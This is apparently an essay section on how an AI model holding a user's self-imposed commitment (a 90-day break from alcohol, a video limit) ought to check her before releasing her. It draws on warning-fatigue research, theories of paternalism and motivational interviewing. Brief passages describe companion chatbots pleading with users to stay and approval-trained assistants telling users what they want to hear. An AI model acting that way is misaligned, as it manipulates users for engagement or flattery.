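An example with invented numbers shows when a check is worth having. Suppose 100 people with commitments like Dana's ask for release. Thirty are having a lapse and, for simplicity, all 30 are also too drunk or overwhelmed for their choice to be voluntary enough. The other 70 are clear-headed and have changed their minds. A good check flags most of the lapses at first, but after months of use it flags far fewer, because many people having a lapse have learned which answer gets them through. At both times, it wrongly flags 14 of the 70 who have changed their minds.

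| | Good check | Worn-out check |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses flagged, out of 30 | 24 | 9 |
| Changes of mind flagged, out of 70 | 14 | 14 |
| Chance that a flagged request is a lapse | 24/38 = 63% | 9/23 = 39% |
| Chance that an unflagged request is a lapse | 6/62 = 10% | 21/77 = 27% |

The holder must then decide whom to hold. Let *C* be the cost of wrongly holding someone who has changed their mind, and *R* the cost of wrongly releasing someone who is having a lapse. If the chance of a lapse is *p*, holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* and releasing has an expected cost of *pR*. Holding is therefore better when

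*p* > *C* / (*C* + *R*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the holder should hold someone only when *p*, the chance that the request is a lapse, is above 50 per cent. Without a check, that chance is 30 per cent for each request, so the holder should release everyone. With the good check, it should hold the 38 people flagged and release the rest. With the worn-out check, even a flagged request has only a 39 per cent chance of being a lapse, so the holder should release everyone, as it would without a check.

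If a wrong release is five times as bad as a wrong hold, the threshold falls to one in six, or about 17 per cent. Without a check, the holder should hold everyone. The good check again changes the decision, because the 62 unflagged people fall below the threshold and can be released. The worn-out check again makes no difference, because even its unflagged requests have a 27 per cent chance of being lapses.

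A holder that trusted the worn-out check would do worse than one that asked nothing. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the loss is 30*C* from releasing everyone and 35*C* from following the worn-out check (14 wrong holds and 21 wrong releases). If a wrong release is five times as bad as a wrong hold, the loss is 70*C* from holding everyone and 119*C* from following the worn-out check. With the good check, the loss is 20*C* in the first case and 44*C* in the second.

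With these numbers, the good check affects whom to hold to a commitment only if wrongly releasing someone is between about 0.6 and 9.3 times as bad as wrongly holding them. The video limit almost certainly falls below that range, because wrongly releasing Dana would lose her one night's sleep at most. The assistant should therefore lift the limit without asking, however good its question is.

For the alcohol, much depends on how long a hold lasts. If it lasts only until breakfast, *C* may be so small that the rule favours holding everyone, and a standard overnight delay would do that without asking anyone a question. If it lasts 50 days, *C* is far larger. The rule also lets a large enough *R* outweigh the harm of a wrong hold, which someone who thinks that a clear-headed adult has a right to be released would reject.

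### Keeping a check from wearing out

The most obvious remedy is to ask rarely. According to Vance and colleagues, an earlier online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues varied how often people saw a message. Those who saw it more often were only a third as likely to notice immediately when it changed. Akhawe and Felt also advise designers to limit the number of warnings. With the alcohol, the question may be rare anyway, because Dana might ask for release only three or four times in 90 days. With the videos, she could see it every evening and would soon stop reading it. The holder doesn't control how often people ask, and those who struggle most will ask most often, so the check will stop working soonest for the people it is supposed to help.

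Adding a second "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help. People clicked through Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fake sites more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, after which further clicks hardly matter. Longer obstacles can deter people, as the typing tasks for blocked apps did, but mainly by adding effort.

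An open question, such as "What has changed since you set this up?", is harder to answer by reflex because the person cannot just tap a button. Some of the UBACC's questions also require people to answer in their own words. In Claude Code, users reject 39 per cent of the assistant's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its single commands. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference also suggests that people read a request when it gives them something to think about.

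However, someone has to interpret an open answer. If the assistant releases Dana no matter what she writes, she can learn to type "nothing" or a single letter. If it judges the answer, she can learn what to write to be released, and people who write well have an advantage. Levy's account of addiction suggests that cues can temporarily change what a person believes, so even a sincere answer may be weak evidence that her choice is unimpaired, though the question may still make her stop and think.

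An AI assistant can easily word the question differently each time. The students' results suggest that this would slow habituation without preventing it. Some changes may have no effect. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried to interrupt people's automatic responses to requests for permission to track them online, using highlighted colours, a social cue and a timer. None of these made a significant difference to which button people clicked, though with only 167 participants a small effect could have gone undetected. Default settings that required people to opt in did reduce acceptance. So what happens when Dana ignores the question may matter more than what the question looks like. If she doesn't answer, the assistant can reasonably leave the 90 days in place.

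Varying the wording could also make Dana's answers on different nights harder to compare. Polite wording changed how many people consented in Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, so a new wording might affect her answer as well as her attention.

Finally, the assistant could ask only when a trigger that Dana named in advance applies, such as its being after ten at night. In the invented example, suppose 25 of the 30 lapses and 20 of the 70 changes of mind come after ten. Asking only then would cut the questions from 100 to 45, and more than half of them would go to people having a lapse. Because people would see the check less often and it would more often be warranted, they should be slower to habituate to it or to see it as a formality.

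The drawback is that the five people who lapse earlier in the day would get no question. Dana could also learn to ask at 21:55, and the assistant would then have to release her without a check unless she had told it to treat requests just before ten the same way.

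## Is it disrespectful to check a competent adult's state of mind?

Even an accurate check can be insulting. Suppose Dana, sober and clear-headed, asks at 23:40 to be released from a commitment, and the assistant asks whether she is in a good state to decide. It will release her whatever she answers. Answering takes her ten seconds, but she may feel that a competent adult shouldn't have to.

The usual case against paternalism is about limits on liberty, so it hardly covers the complaint that checking is disrespectful. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, notes that anti-paternalism typically allows people to greet others in the street or give them small gifts, even for their own good. A ten-second question imposes little more than a greeting does. It doesn't stop Dana from doing anything, so if it wrongs her, it must be because of what it implies about her.

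### What a question might imply

Seana Shiffrin holds that paternalists put their own judgement in place of someone else's. According to the definition that Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes from her, A treats B paternalistically when:

- A aims to affect B, or something within B's legitimate control;
- A substitutes A's own judgement or agency for B's;
- the matter concerns B's interests, or is otherwise B's to decide;
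- A does this because A regards A's own judgement or agency as better than B's in some respect.

Refusing to release a sober Dana until day 90 for her own good would meet all four conditions. A question that always ends in release doesn't meet the second condition, because Dana still decides. But Shiffrin thinks the insult comes mainly from the motive. If a company added the question because it thought people like Dana couldn't run their own lives, its motive would be insulting even though nobody had replaced her judgement.

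Jonathan Quong puts more weight on the paternalist's low opinion of the other person. He thinks paternalists act on a negative judgement about someone's practical reasoning, willpower or ability to manage emotions. On his account, they needn't think they would do better themselves, since people can hide a friend's cigarettes without believing they have more willpower. This makes his view easier to apply to an AI assistant, which has no cravings to resist.

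However, a holder can ask Dana a question without judging that she can't choose. It may ask because it doesn't know whether tonight's request is a lapse. Dana also judged herself negatively on day 1, when she decided that she needed a guard. A holder can take that judgement seriously without looking down on her, but it would be looking down on her if it went on to treat her as generally unable to run her life.

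Cornell thinks an action is paternalistic, whatever its motive, if it offers people some benefit while implying that someone else knows better than they do what is good for them. It is wrong to the extent that the implication is insulting, and people can insult others without meaning to. For example, if a park ranger puts up a sign banning climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens, without a thought for the climbers, they could still reasonably call the sign paternalistic. This approach also suits software, because several people may have written the assistant's rule for different reasons. Cornell makes the same point about legislatures.

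One of Cornell's examples comes close to Dana's check. A smoker's best friend says quitting is the smoker's own decision but keeps raising the subject. He tapes pictures of the smoker's children to the cigarette packets and emails photographs of ruined organs. He also demands that the smoker ask permission to smoke around him, as "an extra hurdle", though he always says yes. Cornell thinks this is almost certainly unacceptable, while a single coercive intervention by a friend who also smokes may be permissible. Unlike the single intervention, which implies only that the smoker needs help this once, the constant hints imply that the smoker's judgement is generally worse.

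So a check can be disrespectful even if the checker never refuses. But the friend in the example does several irritating things at once, none of which the smoker asked for, so the example doesn't show that asking alone is wrong. Three or four questions in 90 days are also very different from constant hints, though a question every evening about the video limit would be much more like the friend's behaviour.

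Cholbi (2016) argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalism is insulting because it intrudes on how a person reasons. He describes three powers people use to make a choice and act on it. Recognition is seeing an option as worth considering, discrimination is choosing among the options, and satisfaction is carrying out the choice.

In Cholbi's example, a recovered alcoholic wants her adult child not to drink. She could try to keep him from ever learning the appeal of alcohol, perhaps by choosing restaurants that don't serve it and interfering with his friendships. She could exaggerate its dangers. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide a heavy-drinking friend's invitation from him. She deceives him in all three cases, but Cholbi thinks the first, which interferes with recognition, is the worst and the last, which interferes with satisfaction, is the least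 bad. The first determines which goals he can consider, while the last only affects how he pursues a goal he already has.

This explains why some questions feel more intrusive than others. Asking Dana "Do you still want to finish the 90 days?" checks whether her request fits her goal, while asking "Is drinking in moderation really wise for you?" challenges the goal itself. Cholbi says a conscientious paternalist will interfere with the least fundamental power that serves the purpose. So the assistant should ask whether Dana still has the goal, not whether she ought to have it.

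Cholbi's ranking covers only the wrongness that comes from paternalism. If the assistant falsely told Dana that the shop's website was down, it would interfere only with satisfaction, but it would also be lying to her, which is a separate wrong.

### Giving reasons can be insulting too

A holder that only talks may still be disrespectful. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when distrust of the person's agency motivates the offer, the offer conveys that distrust, and it intrudes on the person's own business. Cornell illustrates how giving information can be disrespectful with the example of politely telling everyone in a McDonald's queue the nutritional facts about their meals. Cholbi accepts Tsai's point and adds that timing and tone matter. Someone who floods another person with relevant reasons while pressing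 for a quick decision leaves no room to think them over.

A question gives Dana less to deal with than a list of reasons, but it can still meet Tsai's conditions, depending on why the assistant asks. "Do you want to end the 90 days, or just take tonight off?" is a request for an instruction, like one a shop assistant might make about an order. "Are you in the right state to decide this?" expresses doubt about Dana herself.

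*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be paternalistic, but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. On that view, the assistant's first question may be harmless, because Dana hasn't objected to it. Asking again after she has said "don't ask me" is harder to defend.

Fox (2019), in *What's Special about the Insult of Paternalism?*, doubts that paternalism involves any special insult. Fox describes it as one form of a more ordinary failure, a lack of recognition respect, which roughly means not treating people in a way that fits their standing as persons. If so, we don't need a theory of paternalism to decide whether it is insulting to check someone's state of mind. We can consider who is asking, why, and what has happened before, as we would with any remark that might be rude.

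### If Dana asked for the check

Suppose that on day 1 Dana told the assistant, "Before you let me off, ask me what has changed." Asking her then seems not to be paternalistic, because one of Gerald Dworkin's conditions for paternalism is that the person hasn't consented. By Cholbi's reasoning, the assistant isn't replacing Dana's judgement with its own, because her consent supplies the judgement. He requires only that the consent be minimally rational, and he applies this even to psychiatric patients who agree in advance to the use of force.

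Cornell's account leads to a similar answer by different reasoning. What an action expresses can depend on what could justify it. If Sally doesn't return a call, she may seem uninterested until a friend mentions that she was having her wisdom teeth out. Likewise, Dana might take the question as a slight if a stranger asked it, but that is much harder to do when the assistant can truthfully answer "you asked me to".

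In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall distinguishes considerations that remove disrespect from those that merely outweigh it. Fully informed, rational consent can remove disrespect, while good consequences can only outweigh it. Someone who lies to prevent a disaster may therefore be justified and still owe an apology to the people they lied to. If Dana asked for the check, the assistant has nothing to apologise for. If it checks only because alcohol is dangerous, it may be right to ask, but a sober Dana could reasonably expect it to acknowledge that the question was unwelcome.

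Dana may no longer consent at 23:40, but this matters much less for a question than for a refusal. She can end a question by answering it or telling the assistant to drop it, whereas a refusal could override her for 50 days. Prior authorisation is therefore a much better defence of brief checks than of long ones. It also covers only what she authorised. If she told the assistant to ask her what has changed, that doesn't permit it to ask whether she is drunk, or to ask the same question three times.

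**Consent given long ago** still counts, but for less. Forty days is short enough that Dana probably remembers the conversation. If the commitment had renewed itself every 90 days for two years, "you asked me to" would still be true, but it would be weak evidence of what she wants now. The assistant could ask at each renewal whether she still wants the check.

Consent buried in settings hardly makes the check less disrespectful. If Dana accepted the default options without noticing one called "confirm before ending", she neither asked for the question nor knew she would get it. The company might cite the setting in a dispute about its terms, but the question would be just as insulting. A simple test is whether the assistant could repeat Dana's request to her in words she would recognise as her own.

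### If everyone gets the same question

Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues against Quong that the state doesn't deny or diminish people's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement about their abilities. General laws are also less likely to stigmatise anyone than paternalism between individuals, because they discriminate less between people.

Tsai similarly says in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that an official who says Americans should save more is less insulting than an in-law who tells you that *you* should. A company's rule is more like the official's remark. If Dana knows that everyone who ends a commitment gets the same question, she has no reason to think the assistant has singled her out.

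But asking everyone doesn't guarantee respect. Cornell's campaigner at McDonald's treats the whole queue alike. Tsai also objects to rules that let people buy food with government assistance but exclude unhealthy food. The rules apply to every recipient, and they still imply that poor people can't handle their own affairs. So it matters which group the check covers:

| Who gets the question | What it implies about them |
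|---|---|
| Everyone who ends any commitment, including a video limit | Almost nothing, but people would soon see it too often to read it |
| Everyone who ends a commitment about alcohol | That more is at stake for them, which is true for many |
| Everyone with a diagnosis of alcohol dependence | That the diagnosis makes their decisions suspect |

The middle group is the easiest to defend. The company can justify asking by pointing to the danger of a mistake, which doesn't require a low opinion of anyone's mind. The question is also a very small burden on clear-headed people, provided that it stays a question. A compulsory night's delay for everyone would hold up many people who had given no reason for doubt.

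### If something about Dana sets it off

If the assistant questions only people it suspects of drinking, it bothers fewer people but accuses each of them more directly, because Dana can infer from being questioned that it suspects her.

Cholbi draws on Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect". Carter thinks that respecting people who meet a minimum standard of competence means not looking behind the face they present as moral agents. When we can't help noticing how well or badly they reason, we shouldn't let it affect how we treat them. An assistant that analysed the rhythm of Dana's typing for signs of drinking would therefore be disrespectful even if its guesses were right.

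Soft paternalists can't fully accept this. Feinberg wants the people who check to look for evidence of impairment themselves. Carter allows the assessments needed to tell whether someone has the minimum abilities, but that standard is low. Dana could be well above it and still be too drunk to decide about 90 days.

Part of the conflict disappears if the assistant relies on what Dana openly shows. If she writes that she has had four glasses, or her message makes no sense, the assistant doesn't have to probe further. A trigger she named in advance is better still, because the doubt about her judgement is then her own. Keeping a hidden score of her sobriety would be much worse, since she could neither see nor challenge it.

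Marshall's argument about politics suggests another problem with suspicion. People often hold political beliefs for personal reasons, such as loyalty to friends, but pride themselves on having reached them by reasoning. Marshall thinks anyone who tries to change such a belief risks being insensitive by ignoring the personal reasons, uncivil by mentioning them, or manipulative by working on them covertly.

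Dana's assistant could face the same choice if she says that she has decided to drink in moderation and it suspects a craving. It could ignore its suspicion and argue about moderation, ask whether this is the craving talking, or quietly steer her away from the subject. A fixed question that she chose in advance avoids most of this, because asking it offers no theory about why she wants a drink. (The next section discusses how to word such a conversation.)

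Tsai argues that the shared history, mutual knowledge and trust in a close relationship can weaken or cancel the objections to paternalism. One of his examples is a person who ignores a sibling's request to stop at the liquor store, for fear that the sibling will become dependent on alcohol. An assistant may have months of Dana's messages, but she doesn't know it in the same way. Those messages may help it guess better, but they don't give it a sibling's standing to interfere.

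### Letting her go without a word

Saying nothing can also be disrespectful. Suppose Dana has asked a friend to talk to her before giving back her wine, and at 23:40 he hands it over without looking up from his phone. In the morning she could fairly complain that he hadn't taken her seriously. Cholbi says respecting people includes supposing that their ends rest on adequate reasons. Finishing the 90 days was one of Dana's ends, and the friend treated it as if it had never mattered.

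This reply is strong when Dana asked for a conversation, and especially strong in a lapse, because she still holds the goal. It is weaker if she only asked the assistant to refuse her for 90 days. She kept the right to end that arrangement, so a holder that ends it when she clearly asks has given her what she is entitled to. The reply never supports more than asking, because a holder that rejects her answer out of respect for her goal is ignoring her current wish. It has almost no force for the video limit, since few people would feel let down by an app that let them watch a video.

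### When the exit step serves the company

So far we have assumed that the holder asks for Dana's sake. De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, plead with users to stay when they say goodbye. These users were only ending a conversation, but their case shows that a message can sound caring while serving the company by keeping people from leaving.

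Fox thinks interference is paternalistic only if the person interfering acts for the other person's sake. If so, a plea designed to keep customers isn't paternalism, and a company can't defend it with arguments about when paternalism is justified. Prior consent is not much of a defence either. Cholbi notes that consent may not answer other charges, such as manipulation, so Dana's request to be asked a question wouldn't excuse a message meant to make her feel guilty.

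Dana can't see a company's motives, whether it profits from her sobriety or from her wine, but Cornell's approach lets her ask how the company could justify each step to her. It can point to her own request to justify asking her once about the 90 days, but not to justify a third confirmation screen or a sad message about losing her streak.

### How AI developers treat adults' choices

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Users may also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, unless there are signs of risk. By analogy, Dana should be able to switch off a check that exists only for her benefit, unless she had told the assistant to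 keep it on.

In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. They apply uniformly, based on how long someone has been chatting and not on a judgement about their state of mind. That October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that restrictions the company had introduced out of concern for mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and he promised to treat adult users like adults.

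Altman's account is weak evidence about how users felt, because OpenAI gains when people use ChatGPT more. Annoyance doesn't prove disrespect either. Tsai points out that the wrong is being treated as incompetent, and people can feel insulted when nobody has treated them that way. Still, uniform caution predictably leads to the complaint Altman describes, because people who were never at risk put up with restrictions meant for others. A restriction also burdens them more than a question they can answer in ten seconds.

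## How can someone discuss a change of goal without steering it?

If the assistant goes beyond a single question to Dana, its wording can push her towards the wine or away from it. Counsellors have the same difficulty with clients who both want and don't want to change. Many use motivational interviewing, which the psychologist William Miller introduced in 1983 for talking to problem drinkers and later developed with Stephen Rollnick. The method avoids much of what can make a check insulting, but counsellors normally use it to guide clients towards one outcome.

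### How motivational interviewing works

Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, place the method between directing people, which means telling them what to do, and following them, which means only listening. They compare the counsellor to a travel guide, who knows the country but doesn't decide where the traveller goes. They call the attitude behind the method its "spirit", which has four parts:

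- **Partnership:** clients know more about their own lives than the counsellor does.
- **Acceptance:** the counsellor doesn't judge or shame clients, though this doesn't mean agreeing with them.
- **Compassion:** the counsellor puts the client's good first.
- **Empowerment:** the counsellor looks for strengths that clients already have and supports their freedom to choose.

The current edition of *Motivational Interviewing* divides the work into four tasks, each with a question: engaging ("Can we walk together?"), focusing ("Where are we going?"), evoking ("Why would you go there?") and planning ("How will you get there?").

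Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, list the core skills as open questions, affirmations of the client's strengths, reflections and summaries. With Dana, "What made you choose 90 days?" would be an open question. "You're worn out, and a drink sounds like the quickest way to feel better" would be a reflection, which restates what she seems to mean. Counsellors also ask permission before raising a subject. NEJM's *Motivational Interviewing* (2023) recommends asking patients what they want to discuss, telling them what the clinician would like to cover, and then checking that they agree.

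The method relies on distinguishing change talk, which is whatever clients say in favour of changing, from sustain talk, which is whatever they say in favour of staying as they are. When a counsellor is helping Dana to stop drinking, "I want my mornings back" is change talk and "One glass never hurt anyone" is sustain talk. The terms are confusing here because Dana's reasons for changing her mind and going back to drinking count as sustain talk.

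The NEJM guide tells clinicians to "selectively strengthen the side that wants to change" by drawing out and reflecting change talk and deflecting or suppressing sustain talk. An assistant that followed this advice would play down the reasons for moderation that Dana had spent a week thinking about.

### Does leaning work?

Counsellors try to steer clients towards change by getting them to make the case for it. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, explains that people who argue for a position on something that matters to them, without obvious coercion, are likely to move towards it.

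Miller and Rollnick count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving motivational interviewing, but the results vary. In New Zealand, Sellman and colleagues (2001) compared it with counselling that made no attempt to influence the direction of change, each added to the usual treatment for alcohol dependence. Six months later, the motivational interviewing group had lower rates of heavy drinking than the other group, which had done no better than people who received only the usual treatment. This suggests that steering clients towards change was what helped. But in a 2003 trial for which Miller wrote the manual and trained the therapists, a version of his method had no effect on clients' outcomes.

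Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, examined existing reviews because it was still unclear whom motivational interviewing helps most. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use*, a meta-analysis about homeless people, combines three studies of the method. It reduced substance use by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.56 to an increase of 0.01. The prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, runs from a reduction of 2.07 to an increase of 1.53. It is therefore hard to say what the method would do for any particular group, and even harder to say what it would do for Dana.

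### Equipoise

Miller uses "equipoise" to mean a conscious decision not to steer someone toward either choice. His clearest example is a person deciding whether to have children, a choice he considers none of the counsellor's business. He would, however, steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, and a sex offender who is contemplating new victims. He is less sure about a teenager deciding whether to use condoms, but he is inclined to steer.

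For such cases he recommends the "waitress test", which he credits to his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and considers whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion.

The test is useful for a public clinic but less useful for Dana's assistant. It relies on what a stranger would think of the client's choice, and under soft paternalism, a stranger's view of whether a risk is worth taking can't settle the matter. It also depends on the counsellor's job. A counsellor at an addiction clinic has a duty to help people stop, whereas Dana gave her assistant a much narrower instruction.

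Staying neutral takes skill. Miller reports that Charles Truax studied transcripts of sessions by Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, and found that Rogers responded differently to certain kinds of statement, though Rogers denied it. Miller recommends avoiding this with a decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the pros and cons of each option in questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries.

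### Weighing both sides can weaken a goal

Discussing both sides of a decision equally may still steer someone toward one of them. Carey and colleagues (2006) ran a trial with 509 heavy drinkers. Motivational interviewing alone reduced their drinking, but the version with an added decisional balance exercise, in which people weigh pros and cons, did no better than the comparison conditions. The researchers suspected that the exercise reminded people what they liked about drinking.

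In four experiments, Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) found that considering a goal's good and bad consequences made people less committed to it if they were still deciding whether to pursue it, but more committed if they had already decided. The people who had already decided may have been defending their decision.

The questions that follow a list of pros and cons seem to matter too. LaBrie and colleagues (2006) asked students about the pros and cons of drinking, then asked them to say more about their most important reasons for drinking less. The students cut their drinking substantially. A counsellor could therefore discuss both sides evenly and still steer the person by asking them, at the end, to say more about only one side.

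If Dana is wavering at 23:40, going through the pros and cons of the 90 days might weaken her commitment to them, which would be harmful if she is having a lapse. If she has settled on moderation after a week's thought, the same exercise will probably make her surer of it. A discussion in equipoise is fair to both options, but it still affects the person's commitment.

### Is it manipulation?

Black and Forsberg argue that motivational interviewing can manipulate people. A counsellor who draws out only what the client says in favour of one option may obscure good reasons against it, so the client decides without deliberating properly. Miller and Rollnick claim that the method works only if the change fits the client's own goals or values. Black and Forsberg doubt this, because encouraging anything the client says in favour of an option may influence what they do.

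Suppose, after Dana's week of thought, the assistant asks her only why she first stopped drinking and what has improved since. She answers honestly, hears herself praising sobriety, and continues with the 90 days without having mentioned any reason for moderation.

Defenders of motivational interviewing usually answer the charge of steering by saying that the motives are the client's own. In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, Miller sees no conflict with autonomy, since the counsellor draws out people's own reasons and they make their own choices. Rollnick and Miller include "a way of tricking people into doing what you want them to do" in a list of ten things that the method is not.

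This reply is too quick, because an editor can cut an interview so that every word is the speaker's own and still misrepresent her. The reply is better when the client has chosen the direction, because the counsellor is then selecting reasons for a purpose the client shares. Dana chose a direction on day 1, and it is still hers during the lapse.

The "spirit" of motivational interviewing doesn't solve the problem either. Black and Forsberg imagine a bookmaker who uses the method to encourage a thrill-seeker to place risky bets. This might respect the thrill-seeker's wishes, but it exploits him. They also imagine an oncologist who sincerely wants the best for a patient but steers her towards another round of chemotherapy that she has good reasons to refuse. So they think whether using the method is ethical depends on facts outside it, such as how much the client would benefit and how far the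 conversation would respect her autonomy.

They don't reject the method, since the alternatives may be worse. They think the benefits of taking HIV medicine regularly justify some risk of manipulation. But those benefits include protecting other people from infection, whereas Dana's sobriety may protect only her.

*From Persuasion to Partnership*, about vets who use the method with animal owners, treats influence as unavoidable and asks how consciously vets use it and to what ends. An assistant's developers choose in advance which way it leans, so they have little excuse for not knowing. They could also have it tell Dana, "You asked me to help you finish, so I'll lean that way unless you'd rather I didn't." If a method works only when people don't notice the leaning, that is a good reason not to use it.

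### Telling people they are free to choose

Miller and Rollnick say that openly acknowledging people's freedom to choose often makes them less defensive. Other researchers have tested a similar phrase, "but you are free to refuse", as a way of getting people to agree to requests. If that phrase worked well, an assistant that told Dana "it's up to you" could be using the reminder of her freedom to get her to agree.

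The evidence that the "but-you-are-free" technique works is weak. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias. Those studies showed no clear effect, with an average of *g* = 0.11 (about a tenth of a standard deviation) and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The published studies also scored below 10 per cent on an index of replicability.

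The assistant's only reason for telling Dana that the choice is hers should therefore be that it is true. If the assistant intends to refuse her whatever she says, telling her this would be a lie.

### Chatbots as counsellors

Developers can program a language model with all these skills. Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, warn that malicious actors could use such models to apply motivational interviewing, and test whether the models can distinguish ethical from unethical uses.

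A chatbot that reflects and summarises flawlessly might still do its users little good, because fidelity (how closely a counsellor follows the method) is a poor guide to whether it would help. In a 2013 meta-analysis of trials in medical settings, Lundahl and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that measured fidelity than in those that did not.

There is some evidence that chatbots can help people reach goals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Terblanche and colleagues in which chatbot users reached their goals about as often as people with human coaches. Both groups did better than people who received only information.

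Schimpf and colleagues then tested which parts of a chatbot help people set a goal. They randomly assigned 543 people in Britain to one of five chatbots. The simplest gave written advice and a place to type an answer. The others led people through the process step by step, and some also used a 2024 language model to suggest examples, to give feedback on vague answers, or to do both. The average results were:

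| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

The most elaborate chatbot produced much clearer goals and plans than the simplest, but its users were less inclined to act on them. This difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = .005), though it comes from an exploratory analysis of one question. Commitment was also lower, but the overall effect wasn't statistically significant. Nobody checked whether participants went on to reach their goals.

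Schimpf and colleagues suggest that making a goal concrete may show people how much effort it will take, or that people may feel a detailed goal is no longer their own. They add that lower commitment can be useful if it reflects a more realistic view of the goal. For Dana, either explanation is a reason to keep the conversation short and let her do most of the work. If an assistant drafted her a detailed plan at 23:40, the plan might be better, but she might be less willing to carry it out.

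People also ask assistants to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort someone's view of reality, or lead them to judgements that weren't authentically theirs or to actions against their values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but rates were substantially higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations the assistant acted as a moral arbiter, calling people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them. These judgements were about other people, so they are only indirect evidence of how an assistant would handle Dana's drinking, though it could easily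 answer "Should I just have the wine?" with the same kind of verdict.

The tool mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what people valued or did next. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself, so Dana may ask for its opinion. A bigger worry is that users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more positive ratings than average. If developers train an assistant to win approval, it may learn to tell Dana whatever she wants to hear at 23:40. That would also be steering, because it would push her towards the wine.

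### Two conversations with Dana

Suppose Dana writes, "Let me off the 90 days." The assistant doesn't yet know whether she still holds the goal, so it shouldn't push her toward keeping or dropping it. It answers, "I can do that. Do you still want to finish them, or have you changed your mind about the goal?"

**Leaning towards her goal.** Dana replies that she still wants to finish, but she has had a horrible day and wants a drink. "That sounds hard," the assistant writes. "I'll lift it if you like. Would you like to talk for a minute first?" She agrees. It asks what she hoped for when she chose 90 days, and she says she was sick of losing her mornings. "You wanted your mornings back," it answers, "and tonight you also want this day to be over. What would help most?" She says a bath, or maybe the wine anyway. "It's up to you. Shall I keep the 90 days going, or lift them for tonight?" The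 assistant then does what she chooses.

**Equipoise.** Dana replies that she has thought about it all week and would rather drink in moderation. "I can end the 90 days now," the assistant writes, "or we can go through both options first. Which would you prefer?" If she wants to end them, it does so. If she wants to talk, it asks what she would gain and lose by drinking in moderation, and then by finishing the 90 days. She says that she misses wine at dinner with friends but worries that one glass could become four. She also says that finishing would prove she can do it, but that the number 90 now seems arbitrary. The assistant repeats all four points and asks whether it has missed anything and what she wants to do.

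Either conversation could slide into pressure at several points:

| | Leaning | Equipoise |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer to talk** | The assistant makes the talk a condition of release. | It offers to go through the options again after she has said no. |
| **Questions** | It keeps asking for reasons to stay sober after she has given one. | It asks her to say more about the four glasses, but not about the dinners. |
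| **Summary** | It leaves out her horrible day, or adds "Don't waste 39 days." | It always ends with her worry, or adds "It's only a number, after all." |
| **Decision** | She chooses the wine and it asks whether she is sure. | She chooses moderation and it asks what her friends would think. |

Some of these slips are hard to notice in a single conversation. A company could look for them by counting, across many conversations, how often its assistant asks about each side and which side it mentions last, but Rogers had no such counts while he was talking to his clients.

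Leaning is appropriate only when Dana has said she still holds the goal and has agreed to talk about it, either that night or on day 1. It is then the better choice, because a careful review of the benefits of drinking could weaken a goal she wants to keep. Equipoise is appropriate when she says she has changed her mind or doesn't know whether she has. The assistant can still mention facts she would need to know whichever option she preferred, such as a drug interaction.

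If she says at 23:40 that the whole idea was silly, she may think otherwise at breakfast. The assistant should still not steer her, because it would be arguing against the only view she has given it that night. It can ask her in the morning whether she wants to reinstate the 90 days.

The video limit needs neither conversation, since drawing out Dana's deeper reasons for watching less would take longer than some of the videos.
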